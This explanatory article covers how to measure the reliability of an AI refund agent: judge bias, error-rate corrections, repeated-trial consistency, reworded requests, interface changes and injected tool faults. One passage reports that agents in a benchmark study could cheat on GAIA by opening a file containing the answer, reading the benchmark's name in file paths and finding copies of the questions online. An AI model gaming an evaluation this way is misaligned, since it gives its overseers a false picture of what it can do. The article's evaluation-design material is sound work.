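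Judges may also favour agents built on models from their own company. Relative to GPT-5.5's scores, Claude Opus 4.8's scores were 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents on the 7-point scale. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to self-preference, although the same gap would appear if GPT-5.5 were harsh on Claude agents. If the shop is choosing between models from two companies, it should include a judge from a third.

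### Judges that don't see the evidence

Even a good judge with a good rubric will fail if the software that prepares its input leaves out information the judge needs. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a pipeline that converted recorded trajectories into text for a judge. The converter copied the messages and tool results but omitted every tool call. Agents often call tools without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps the judge had to assess appeared blank.

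The pipeline's own checks passed. The files matched their recorded hashes (digital fingerprints), but this shows only that the files hadn't changed since the hashes were recorded. Two separately written checking programs also found no problems.

To measure the effect of missing tool calls, Xia and colleagues took 30 trajectories and chose one wrong step and one earlier correct step from each. Five judges assessed every step twice, with the tool calls missing and with them restored. A step counted as flagged only if the judge called it an error both times. The table shows how many of the 30 steps were flagged when the text ended at the step being judged.

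| Judge | Wrong steps, calls missing | Wrong steps, calls restored | Correct steps, calls missing | Correct steps, calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

With the calls missing, Luna flagged 22 of the 30 wrong steps but also 23 of the 30 correct ones, so its flags did not help separate the two. Opus 5 usually answered that it could not decide, but the pipeline counted that answer as not flagging an error. An "Unknown" option helps only if the team reports those answers separately.

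Omitting the tool calls also distorted the pipeline's test of whether judges flag more errors when they can read what happened after a step. For Opus 5, the later text seemed to add 13 more flags on wrong steps than on correct ones, but restoring the tool calls reduced that difference to 2.

Xia and colleagues chose this pipeline after finding the fault, so their results don't show how common such faults are. The shop can test for this fault without calling a judge. It writes a trajectory in which the agent issues a $40 refund without sending a message, runs it through the converter, and checks that the tool's name, the order number and the amount all appear in the text. It should also make one of its checks fail on purpose and confirm that the pipeline stops, because later steps in the original pipeline could continue after a failed check and give the judge a damaged file.

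### Correcting for a judge's known errors

If the shop knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true success rate. The method, from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, is a standard way to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The trials that a judge passes are a mixture of real successes and failures that it missed. The true-pass rate is the share of successes that the judge passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of failures that it passes. So:

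observed rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = false-pass rate + true rate × (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Subtracting the false-pass rate from both sides and dividing gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

The judge that passes 95% of successes and 30% of failures understates a drop in the success rate. If the current agent succeeds 90% of the time, the judge will pass 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5% of its trials. If a candidate succeeds 80% of the time, the judge will pass 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%. The 10-point drop appears as 6.5 points, so a gate that blocks any version more than 8 points worse than the current one would let this candidate through. The correction recovers the candidate's true success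 rate, (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80.

The denominator, here 0.65, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. Any true difference in success rates is multiplied by J in the judge's results, so it looks smaller than it is unless the judge is perfect. With these error rates, the judge overstates an agent's success rate if the true rate is below about 86% and understates it if the true rate is higher.

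In practice the shop has to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of trials that people have graded. The set needs enough failures, and these are scarce when the agent usually succeeds. Suppose people find 20 failures and the judge has passed 6 of them. The estimated false-pass rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. Even if the other numbers were exact, an observed success rate of 82% could then mean a true success rate from 68% to 84%. The shop can narrow this range by collecting extra failures, provided they resemble the ones the agent normally produces. It should report the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test itself.

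Comparing two versions is riskier, because the judge may pass more of one version's failures than the other's. Suppose A truly succeeds 84% of the time and B 80%. The judge passes 30% of A's failures but 50% of B's, perhaps because B's closing messages sound more convincing. It therefore passes 84.6% of A's trials and 86% of B's. If the shop corrects both figures with A's error rates, it gets 84% for A and 86% for B, and releases the worse version.

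*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of reversal with real models. Two judges graded exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. One comparison that used shared error rates gave a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive. In simulations with a weak judge, corrected comparisons could be less accurate than those based on the raw grades.

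Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. Another method, PPI++, begins with the human grades and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = human pass rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test set − judge's pass rate on the calibration set)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people pass 84% of B's calibration trials, and the judge passes 88% of those same trials and 86% of B's other trials. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 84% + 0.5 × (86% − 88%) = 83%. An unhelpful judge gets little weight, so it does less damage than it would with the other correction. In Fiedler's simulations, the method stayed fairly reliable even when the judge was weak. However, people generally have to grade some trials from every candidate.

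The shop can avoid much of this work by checking what it can with code, such as the amount of a refund, and using the judge only for questions about what the agent said.

### When a judge scores safety

Measuring more properties of an agent doesn't remove these errors. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for broken rules in trajectories, and they list their reliance on an LLM judge as a limitation. But they instructed the judge to quote the evidence for each violation, so a person can check it.

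Violations are usually much rarer than failed tasks, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of trials, and the judge again passes 95% of good trials and 30% of bad ones. It will flag 70% of the violations and 5% of the clean trials, or 6.3% of all trials. More than three-quarters of those flags are false. If a new version halves the true rate to 1%, the judge still flags about 5.7% of trials, and the shop could easily dismiss a real improvement as noise.

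Judge errors can also make a consistent agent look inconsistent. If an agent succeeds in all five trials of a task and the judge has an independent 95% chance of passing each one, the judge will pass all five only 77% of the time. In the other 23% of cases, the agent will appear to have failed at least one trial.

In 500 trials with a 2% violation rate, the judge would flag about 32, and about 7 of those would be real violations. A person could read all 32 and discard the false alarms. But the judge would also miss about 3 violations, and the person would have to read unflagged trials to find them.

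## Measuring consistency by repeating the same task

Suppose version A always succeeds on 80 of the 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while version B has an 80% chance of success on every task. Both have an accuracy of 80%, so the shop has to run each task several times to tell them apart.

### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and the trials are independent, then for that task:

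pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time (pass^3) and at least one of the three 98% of the time (pass@3). Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. A programmer can ask for five versions of a function and keep the one that works, but the customer with the broken kettle expects the agent to get her refund right the first time.

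For a whole suite, the shop calculates the figure for each task and then averages over the tasks.

| k | A, pass@k | A, pass^k | B, pass@k | B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | 11% |

According to Anthropic, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls toward 0% as k grows. That is true of B, but A stays at 80% on both measures however many trials the shop runs. A team therefore can't work out pass^k from accuracy alone, because raising 0.80 to the fifth power gives about 33%, which is right for B but far too low for A.

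Real agents fall somewhere between the two. In the tests by Li, Ko and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 66.5%. At that rate, an agent like A would have passed all 20 trials on 66.5% of the tasks, and an agent like B on 0.03%. Opus 5 did so on 47.5%, so it was much closer to A.

In practice the shop doesn't know p and has to estimate pass^k from n trials of each task. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives too high an answer on average. If p is 0.5, for example, pass^2 is 0.25, but squaring the success rate observed in five trials gives an average of 0.30. The estimator from *τ-bench* avoids this bias. If c of the n trials succeeded, then for that task:

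estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Suppose the agent passes the kettle task in four of five trials, and k is 2. Six of the ten possible pairs of trials contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.6. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The number of trials per task has to be at least k. When it equals k, a task scores 1 if the agent passed every trial and 0 otherwise, so pass^5 from five trials is the share of tasks that the agent passed all five times.

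### Which version is easier to restrict

A is easier to release with restrictions, provided the shop can recognise the 20 kinds of request that A fails. If they are all gift-card orders, the shop can again send those to its staff. A rule like this wouldn't help with B, because every kind of order fails one time in five. But if A's failures have nothing obvious in common, the shop can't filter them out either, and A's main remaining advantage is that its failures are easier to debug because they recur every time.

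If released without restrictions, A and B would fail the same share of customers, as long as real requests resemble the suite. But A would refuse every gift-card customer, while B might pay one customer and refuse another with an identical order. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three attempts out of five. A company that treats customers differently when their cases are the same risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit.

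B is the better choice when the shop can check an attempt before it takes effect. Suppose the agent only drafts refunds, and code can reliably tell a correct draft from a wrong one. With two attempts, B would produce at least one correct draft 96% of the time, while a second attempt wouldn't help A. If the agent pays refunds directly, a second attempt can't recover money that the first one sent to the wrong person.

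### Outcome consistency

pass^k depends on accuracy as well as consistency. An agent that always succeeds on 30 tasks and never on the other 70 has a pass^5 of 0.30. That is lower than B's 0.33, although this agent's results never vary. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a separate measure, outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

In this formula, p is the success rate observed on a task. The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

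With five trials, a task scores 1 if all five agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The score is the same whether most trials passed or failed. Over many trials, A would score 1 and B 0.36. The score is easier to interpret when converted to the chance that two trials of the same task agree, which is (1 + score) / 2, or 68% for B.

This formula is from the final version of the paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The preprint's formula was faulty, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results. That formula divided the sample variance by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at the observed success rate. Sample variance is calculated by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, so with five trials the ratio was 1.25 whenever the trials disagreed at all. This gave a score of −0.25, which the software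 replaced with 0.

As a result, a task with four successes in five trials scored the same as one with three successes, and the average was the share of tasks on which all trials agreed. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, reports outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but these figures use the old formula and aren't comparable with the later ones.

The corrected formula still gives scores that are too high when there are few trials. Consider a task with p = 0.5, whose true score is 0. Five trials all agree 1/16 of the time, split four to one 5/16 of the time, and split three to two 10/16 of the time. The expected score is:

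1/16 × 1 + 5/16 × 0.36 + 10/16 × 0.04 = 0.2

The expected score from n trials is s + (1 − s)/n, where s is the true score. With five trials, B would average 0.49 instead of its true score of 0.36.

Princeton says that the aim was to describe the observed runs, not to estimate what would happen in others. That works for comparing agents that have all had the same number of trials. A release decision is about future customers, however, so the shop needs an estimate. It can remove the bias with this formula:

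corrected score = (n × observed score − 1) / (n − 1)

The correction turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.49 into 0.36. Without it, a version tested with three trials per task would tend to look more consistent than the same version tested with five.

### Path consistency

*τ-bench* grades only the result, but an agent may reach the same result by a different path each time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which adopts the same four axes, recommends measuring the whole trajectory, because an agent's reliability depends on how it acts throughout a task. Rabanser and colleagues add that varying paths make it harder to audit whether an agent follows the rules.

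They compare every pair of runs of the same task, so five runs give ten pairs. One comparison looks at the mix of actions. If a run consists of four different tool calls, each type has a share of 25%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such sets of shares, P and Q, are:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over the types of action. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two runs have no type of action in common.

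The other measure compares the order of actions using edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. For each measure, the consistency score is 1 minus the measure's average over all pairs and tasks.

Suppose that in one run of the kettle task the agent looks up the order, confirms the customer's identity, reads the policy and issues the refund. The table compares three other runs with this one.

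| Other run | Action mix | Action order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy first, then does the rest | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Reads the policy twice in a row | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Skips the identity check | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The run that skips the identity check gets a higher average than the one that harmlessly reads the policy first, and an agent that skipped the check every time would have perfect path consistency. The shop therefore still needs its explicit rule about confirming identity, and can use path consistency only to see whether the agent's behavior has changed.

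### Resource consistency

An agent may also use very different amounts of time and money on the same request. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on another. To measure this, they take the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of each resource, such as cost, time or number of calls, and average over the resources:

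resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation)

The calculation includes only successful trials, so that differences between successes and failures don't count as unpredictable spending. Suppose five successful kettle refunds cost 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 cents. The mean and standard deviation are both 20 cents, so the coefficient of variation is 1 and the score for cost is 0.37. An agent that always spent $5 on a refund would score 1, so the shop should also check the average cost.

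### How the Princeton study worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA (General AI Assistants) benchmark and the 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* that remained after they removed those with known errors.

GAIA questions are meant to be easy for people, who typically answer more than 90% correctly, but hard for AI systems. An agent may need to search the web, read files and run code. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. Each question has a short answer, and the grader requires an exact match except for small differences in formatting.

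The researchers planned five runs of each task. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer this setting, so they ran with their providers' defaults. Each benchmark had one harness. The airline harness presented the tools and carried out the model's calls, and the GAIA harness ran a loop in which the model reasoned, acted and read the result.

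To measure the other three axes, the researchers also reworded each task five times, changed the format of tools and data, and made tool calls fail at random. They asked each agent, once it had finished, how confident it was, and used GPT-4o to search the trajectories for rule violations.

This design could make agents look more or less consistent than they would be in the shop. The researchers warn that a temperature of zero may overstate reliability if an agent needs a higher setting to perform best. The shop should test with the same settings it uses in production. In the airline tasks, the simulated customer may cause some of the variation between runs.

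Faults in the harness can also affect the scores. For the final version of the study, the Princeton researchers closed three ways agents could cheat on GAIA. Agents could open a file containing the answer, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and find copies of the questions and answers on websites. The researchers also found that missing software had made the agent fail every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet. A fault like that raises outcome consistency, because the agent fails every time.

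### What the repeated runs showed

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists outcome consistency scores from 0.58 to 0.84 for the 15 agents. After correction for the bias from five runs, a score of 0.84 means two runs on the same question agree about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 means they agree about 75% of the time.

The next table compares three of the models on both benchmarks. The airline figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

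| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome | Action mix | Action order | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5, airline | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2, airline | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, airline | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

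The airline scores seem to come from three runs per task, although the paper describes five. An accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 trials (three runs of 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 trials (five runs) gives that figure. GPT-5.5's outcome score is also exactly what three runs would give if they agreed on 21 of the 26 tasks. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2's runs agreed on 20 tasks and Haiku's on 19. Differences of one or two tasks are too small to show that any of these models is more consistent than the others.

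Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so it varies more from run to run. Haiku's score on GAIA fits this finding, but a model that nearly always fails will also get a high consistency score. If a model's accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is the score when every task has the same success rate. On GAIA, that minimum is 0.55 for Haiku and 0.07 for GPT-5.5, so much of Haiku's lead may come from how often it failed.

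The airline tasks allow a fairer comparison, because 20.5% and 79.5% are equally far from 50% and the minimum is the same for both models. On these tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on outcomes and much higher on the order of its actions. A comparison of two models can't overturn a pattern across 15, but the shop should test a smaller model before choosing it in the hope of greater consistency.

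All 15 agents scored higher on GAIA for their mix of actions (0.71 to 0.90) than for the order of those actions (0.53 to 0.79). Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary when they take them, and that more stable planning would help. But the two scores aren't on the same scale. In the kettle example, reading the policy twice lowered the mix score by 0.02 and the order score by 0.20, although no action changed places, so some of the gap may come from extra steps.

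Resource consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, which corresponds roughly to a standard deviation between 26% and 62% of the mean. For the three models in the table, the standard deviation on *τ-bench*'s airline tasks was only 17% to 24% of the mean. The researchers think agents behave more consistently on *τ-bench* because it allows fewer actions. A refund agent works in a similar setting, so the airline results are probably the better guide for the shop.

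Harder questions made resource use less predictable for most models. Gemini and Claude models also took many more actions on them. Outcome consistency usually rose or fell steadily as questions got harder, depending on the model. Where it rose, the model probably failed the hardest questions every time. Consistency was not usually lowest at medium difficulty, as it might have been if agents always passed the easy questions and always failed the hard ones.

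The study also combines outcome, path and resource consistency into one score, with equal weights. This can hide low outcome consistency, which matters most to customers. On average across the two benchmarks, one agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.55, the lowest of the 15. Its combined score is still 0.70, the same as that of GPT-5.2, whose outcome consistency is 0.69. The shop should look at outcome consistency separately.

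### When variation is useful

Rabanser and colleagues agree that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, isn't much use if it produces the same ten ideas every time. Raising the temperature makes output more varied but less consistent. An agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit but may adapt less well to unexpected events, and training an agent to be consistent could stop it from discovering better strategies. Rabanser and colleagues say teams can weight each measure to suit their application, or leave it out.

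This concession is too broad for outcome consistency, because the formula compares grades rather than answers. A brainstorming tool can produce a different list every time and still score 1 if every list meets the success criterion. The refund agent can likewise vary its wording. It loses points only if some trials pass and others fail, and that kind of variation doesn't benefit customers.

Mixed results are acceptable when someone can try many times and keep the best attempt. An engineer who needs one working design and can easily test each proposal should prefer B, because B will almost certainly produce one within ten attempts, while A will never solve the 20 tasks it fails.

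The objection is stronger for path consistency. If the order-lookup tool is down, the shop wants the agent to find the order another way, even though this lowers the score. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving path consistency out of the combined score in such cases and using it for diagnosis. A sharp drop in path consistency from one release to the next is a reason to read some trajectories, but not enough by itself to block the release.

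## Measuring robustness with reworded requests, changed interfaces and injected faults

Repeating a task under identical conditions shows how much an agent varies on its own. In production the conditions change too: customers word the same request differently, the payments team renames a field, and the order database times out. To measure robustness, the shop runs its suite under normal conditions, changes one thing in a way that leaves the correct result the same, and runs the suite again. Rabanser and colleagues score the outcome as:

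robustness = min(accuracy after the change / normal accuracy, 1)

If the agent passes 80 of the 100 tasks normally and 72 when the requests are reworded, it scores 72/80 = 0.90, meaning it kept 90% of its accuracy. The score is capped at 1, even if an agent happens to do better after the change.

The ratio puts strong and weak agents on one scale, but losing the same number of tasks lowers a weak agent's score more. If each loses ten tasks, an agent that normally passes 90 scores 0.89 and one that normally passes 20 scores 0.50. An agent that fails almost every task can also score 1. The shop should therefore always look at the two accuracies as well.

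### Rewording the request

The kettle customer might write "My kettle arrived broken and I would like a refund" or "kettle came smashed, want my money back pls". Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task. Their main results use a style they call naturalistic, which imitates how people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. When a language model plays the customer, they can also instruct it to use the same style for the rest of the conversation.

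Rewording produced larger differences between models than any other change the researchers tried. Most frontier models lost little accuracy on *τ-bench*'s airline tasks, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. The researchers' explanation is that an airline agent has few valid sequences of tool calls, so a slight misreading can't change its actions much. A GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and build on that mistake at every later step. The refund agent is more like the airline agent in this respect.

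Some of the measured effect may come from rewordings that change the task. In one GAIA-style question in the paper, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A naturalistic version gives the city as Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify it. In an airline example from a different style, a customer's three checked bags become "a few bags with me". An agent that books no checked bags for her would fail, though it did what she asked. The software discarded rewordings shorter than 10 characters, but that check wouldn't catch either problem.

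A rewording could easily change the kettle request in the same way. "My kettle is broken" omits that it arrived broken, and a policy that covers damage in delivery but not wear might require the agent to ask how it broke or refuse. Someone at the shop should check that each rewording keeps every fact the result depends on and adds none. Five rewordings of 100 tasks make 500 short messages, which a person can read in an afternoon.

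### Testing without an answer key

To calculate the ratio, the shop has to know which trials passed, but nobody has worked out the correct result for most of the messages in its support queue. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, doesn't need a known correct result because it compares two results with each other. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example of squaring. A tester who doesn't know the square of a number still knows that the number and its negative must have the same square. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation.

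*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies the idea to agents by comparing end states rather than text. The shop runs the agent on a real message and a copy of the customer's records, resets the copy, and runs the agent again with the message reworded. If one run pays $40 and the other pays nothing, at least one of them is wrong, and the shop can tell this without deciding what the customer was owed. Under other relations, the result should change. For example, the refund should rise by $5 if the customer paid $45 instead of $40, and there should be no refund if she bought the kettle 14 months ago instead of nine days ago. Once the shop has written a relation, it can apply it to thousands of messages.

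The method misses mistakes that the agent makes with both the original and the reworded request. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses every gift-card refund will pass any number of rewording tests on gift-card orders.

It also gives false alarms when the agent is inconsistent. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), testers treat any violation of a relation as a failure, a rule that suits deterministic software. Version B, which has an 80% chance of success on every task, would succeed once and fail once in 32% of pairs even if the two messages were identical. The shop should run some pairs of identical messages as a control and suspect the wording only if results differ more often in reworded pairs.

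### Changing the interface

Suppose the order tool used to return "order_date: 2026-11-26" and "amount_paid: 40.00". After an update, it returns "orderDate: Nov 26, 2026" and "amountPaid: 40.00 USD", with the fields in a different order and inside an extra layer labelled "data". The facts are the same, so the customer should still get $40.

Rabanser and colleagues made changes like these to the airline tools. They switched the naming style, changed the time format from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, wrapped the responses in an extra layer and renamed the parameters the agent had to fill in. Most models had an interface score close to 1 on the airline tasks and fairly high on GAIA. The changes on GAIA also affected the question, for example by putting it in lower case and adding "please" and "thank you", so the interface score there partly measures rewording.

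Language models cope with renamed fields, probably because "amountPaid" is as readable as "amount_paid". Adding tools seems riskier. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed and reordered parameters, put outdated examples into tool descriptions, and added tools that resembled the right one. On 200 function-calling tasks, the combined changes caused Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to fail 45 calls it had previously got right. When they tested each kind of change separately on another benchmark, the added tools caused most of the failures. For the shop, adding a store-credit tool next to the refund tool may be riskier than renaming every field in the database.

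All 45 broken calls were invalid or incomplete, so ordinary code could detect them before they ran. Sending the validation errors back to the model, and letting it choose again when it had named no tool, recovered 33 of them. Repeating the same prompt helped very little. Developers who see a low interface score may therefore need a better harness rather than a different model.

The researchers invented these changes but compared them with 11 real entries in Notion's and Stripe's changelogs. Six matched directly and three were similar. The other two were larger restructurings, which the experiment didn't cover. Rabanser and colleagues likewise say that their changes don't include database migrations or new versions of a tool's interface, so a shop that is about to replace its payment provider shouldn't be reassured by a score near 1.

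### Making the tools fail

Fault-injection software sits between the agent and its tools and causes tool failures on purpose. The payment tool might time out, or refuse the refund because it has received too many requests in the last minute (a rate limit). The order tool might return only half of the order (a partial response). If the problem soon passes, the correct end state is still one refund of $40. Most teams skip this kind of testing. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience or similar requirements, and most of those were about security.

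Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of calls, and most models again scored close to the maximum. Princeton's *Key Findings* calls it counterintuitive that models tolerate real infrastructure faults but do worse when requests are reworded.

The paper's pseudocode suggests a simpler explanation. When the injector is set to cause a fault, it first retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. So only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. In a kettle refund with four tool calls, the agent would see no error in 92% of trials, so an agent that gave up at the first error would still score about 0.92. With 20 calls, about a third of trials would contain an error, whereas rewording affects every trial in which it is used.

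The ceiling result is good evidence that current agents can handle rare, brief faults. It doesn't show that they handle faults better than rewording, because the agents faced far more rewording than faults.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher test, which made the first tool call fail in every fault trial and checked whether the agent recovered on its next turn. The order was reversed across its 21 models, with faults lowering accuracy by roughly 30% and typos and rewordings lowering it by less than 5%. Most of these models were much smaller than the ones a shop would use, and each task was a single request, so a shop's agent may lose a different amount of accuracy.

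In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from public projects that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. They then injected faults based on the reported failures, in the same proportions. Two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, each ran 25 tasks in three harnesses. The average task-completion score from an LLM judge fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet over 90% of runs still finished, so a team that monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one.

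These faults are probably harsher than those in normal operation. About 91% were permanent, and people are more likely to report a tool that never works than one that fails for a minute. The researchers therefore call the mix a stress profile.

Permanent faults also change what counts as success. If the payment tool stays down, no agent can pay the refund, and the best result is to tell the customer so and pass her request to staff. The ratio then no longer measures robustness, so the shop needs a separate task for an outage, with its own success criterion.

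Iannillo and colleagues also recorded which faults actually occurred. No fault occurred in 12% of the runs meant to contain them, and excluding those runs raised the loss from 60% to 67%. The shop should keep the same record and report the trials with a visible fault separately.

### Faults that look like normal answers

An agent can respond to an error message by trying again, but wrong or missing data is harder to notice. If the order tool drops the second page of an order, the refund agent may confidently tell a customer that she never bought the kettle listed there. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 trials when a tool failed to run properly, depending on the fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned poor data.

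Gou Tan, Zhensu Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern using AgentChaos, a tool they released in 2026 that injects faults into the language model's responses. It intercepts the provider's replies to the harness and can replace them with errors, delay them, empty them, cut them to 30% of their length, garble them or put them in the wrong format. Variations in timing and combination bring the total to 65 faults. Agents often detected server errors and retried, while shortened replies looked valid and passed into later steps. Shortening did the most harm of any basic fault, yet existing diagnostic methods identified it correctly only 4.3% of the time.

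The table shows the percentage-point drop in success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Each figure is an average over many faults.

| Model | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD | MapCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 24.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 18.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 46.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 46.8 |

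The ranking of the systems by robustness varies with the model, although the project's website says that it is identical for all four models and concludes that architecture determines robustness. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other models. Only MapCoder ranked the same with all four, as the least robust. It passes work along a fixed line from planner to coder to debugger, and AgentChaos reports that a single early fault can cut the success rate of such a pipeline by up to 84 points. That is a good reason to avoid fixed pipelines, but the choice among the other three systems may depend on the model.

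### The refund that goes through twice

An agent that retries a refund after a timeout risks issuing it twice, because it can't tell whether the refund failed or only the confirmation was lost.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this with recorded model outputs and a simulated target system. When the response to a completed action was lost or delayed, the simpler versions of the software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the version with full safeguards never repeated it. Its safeguards include a fixed identifier for each action, which lets the payment service recognise and ignore a repeated request.

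The identifier prevents the double payment, but the agent can't use it to find out whether the first one went through. When Xu switched off the step that checks the target system after a crash, none of the 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash was repeated, but all of them stayed unresolved. The kettle customer would have her $40, but the agent couldn't confirm it. The model's outputs were fixed in advance, so this experiment tested the harness, and the shop could fix the problem without changing the model.

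Neither Princeton's fault test nor *ReliabilityBench* would reveal a double refund caused by a lost confirmation. In the pseudocode of both, a call that times out never runs, so retrying is always safe. The shop has to write its own test for this fault, in which the payment tool issues the refund but returns a timeout instead of a confirmation. The test should then check that the database ends up with exactly one refund.

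### ReliabilityBench

Gupta combined repeated trials, changed requests and injected faults in one experiment of 1,280 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% under medium perturbation, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

Besides new wording, medium perturbation can add irrelevant details and mid-request corrections. For example, a customer might ask about a toaster and then say she meant the kettle. The request is harder to follow, but the correct end state is the same.

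The experiment was also small, with 20 tasks and two trials per setting. Gemini's percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160 trials, eight per task. The loss of 14 successes could therefore come entirely from two tasks that failed every time after the change, rather than from a general weakness.

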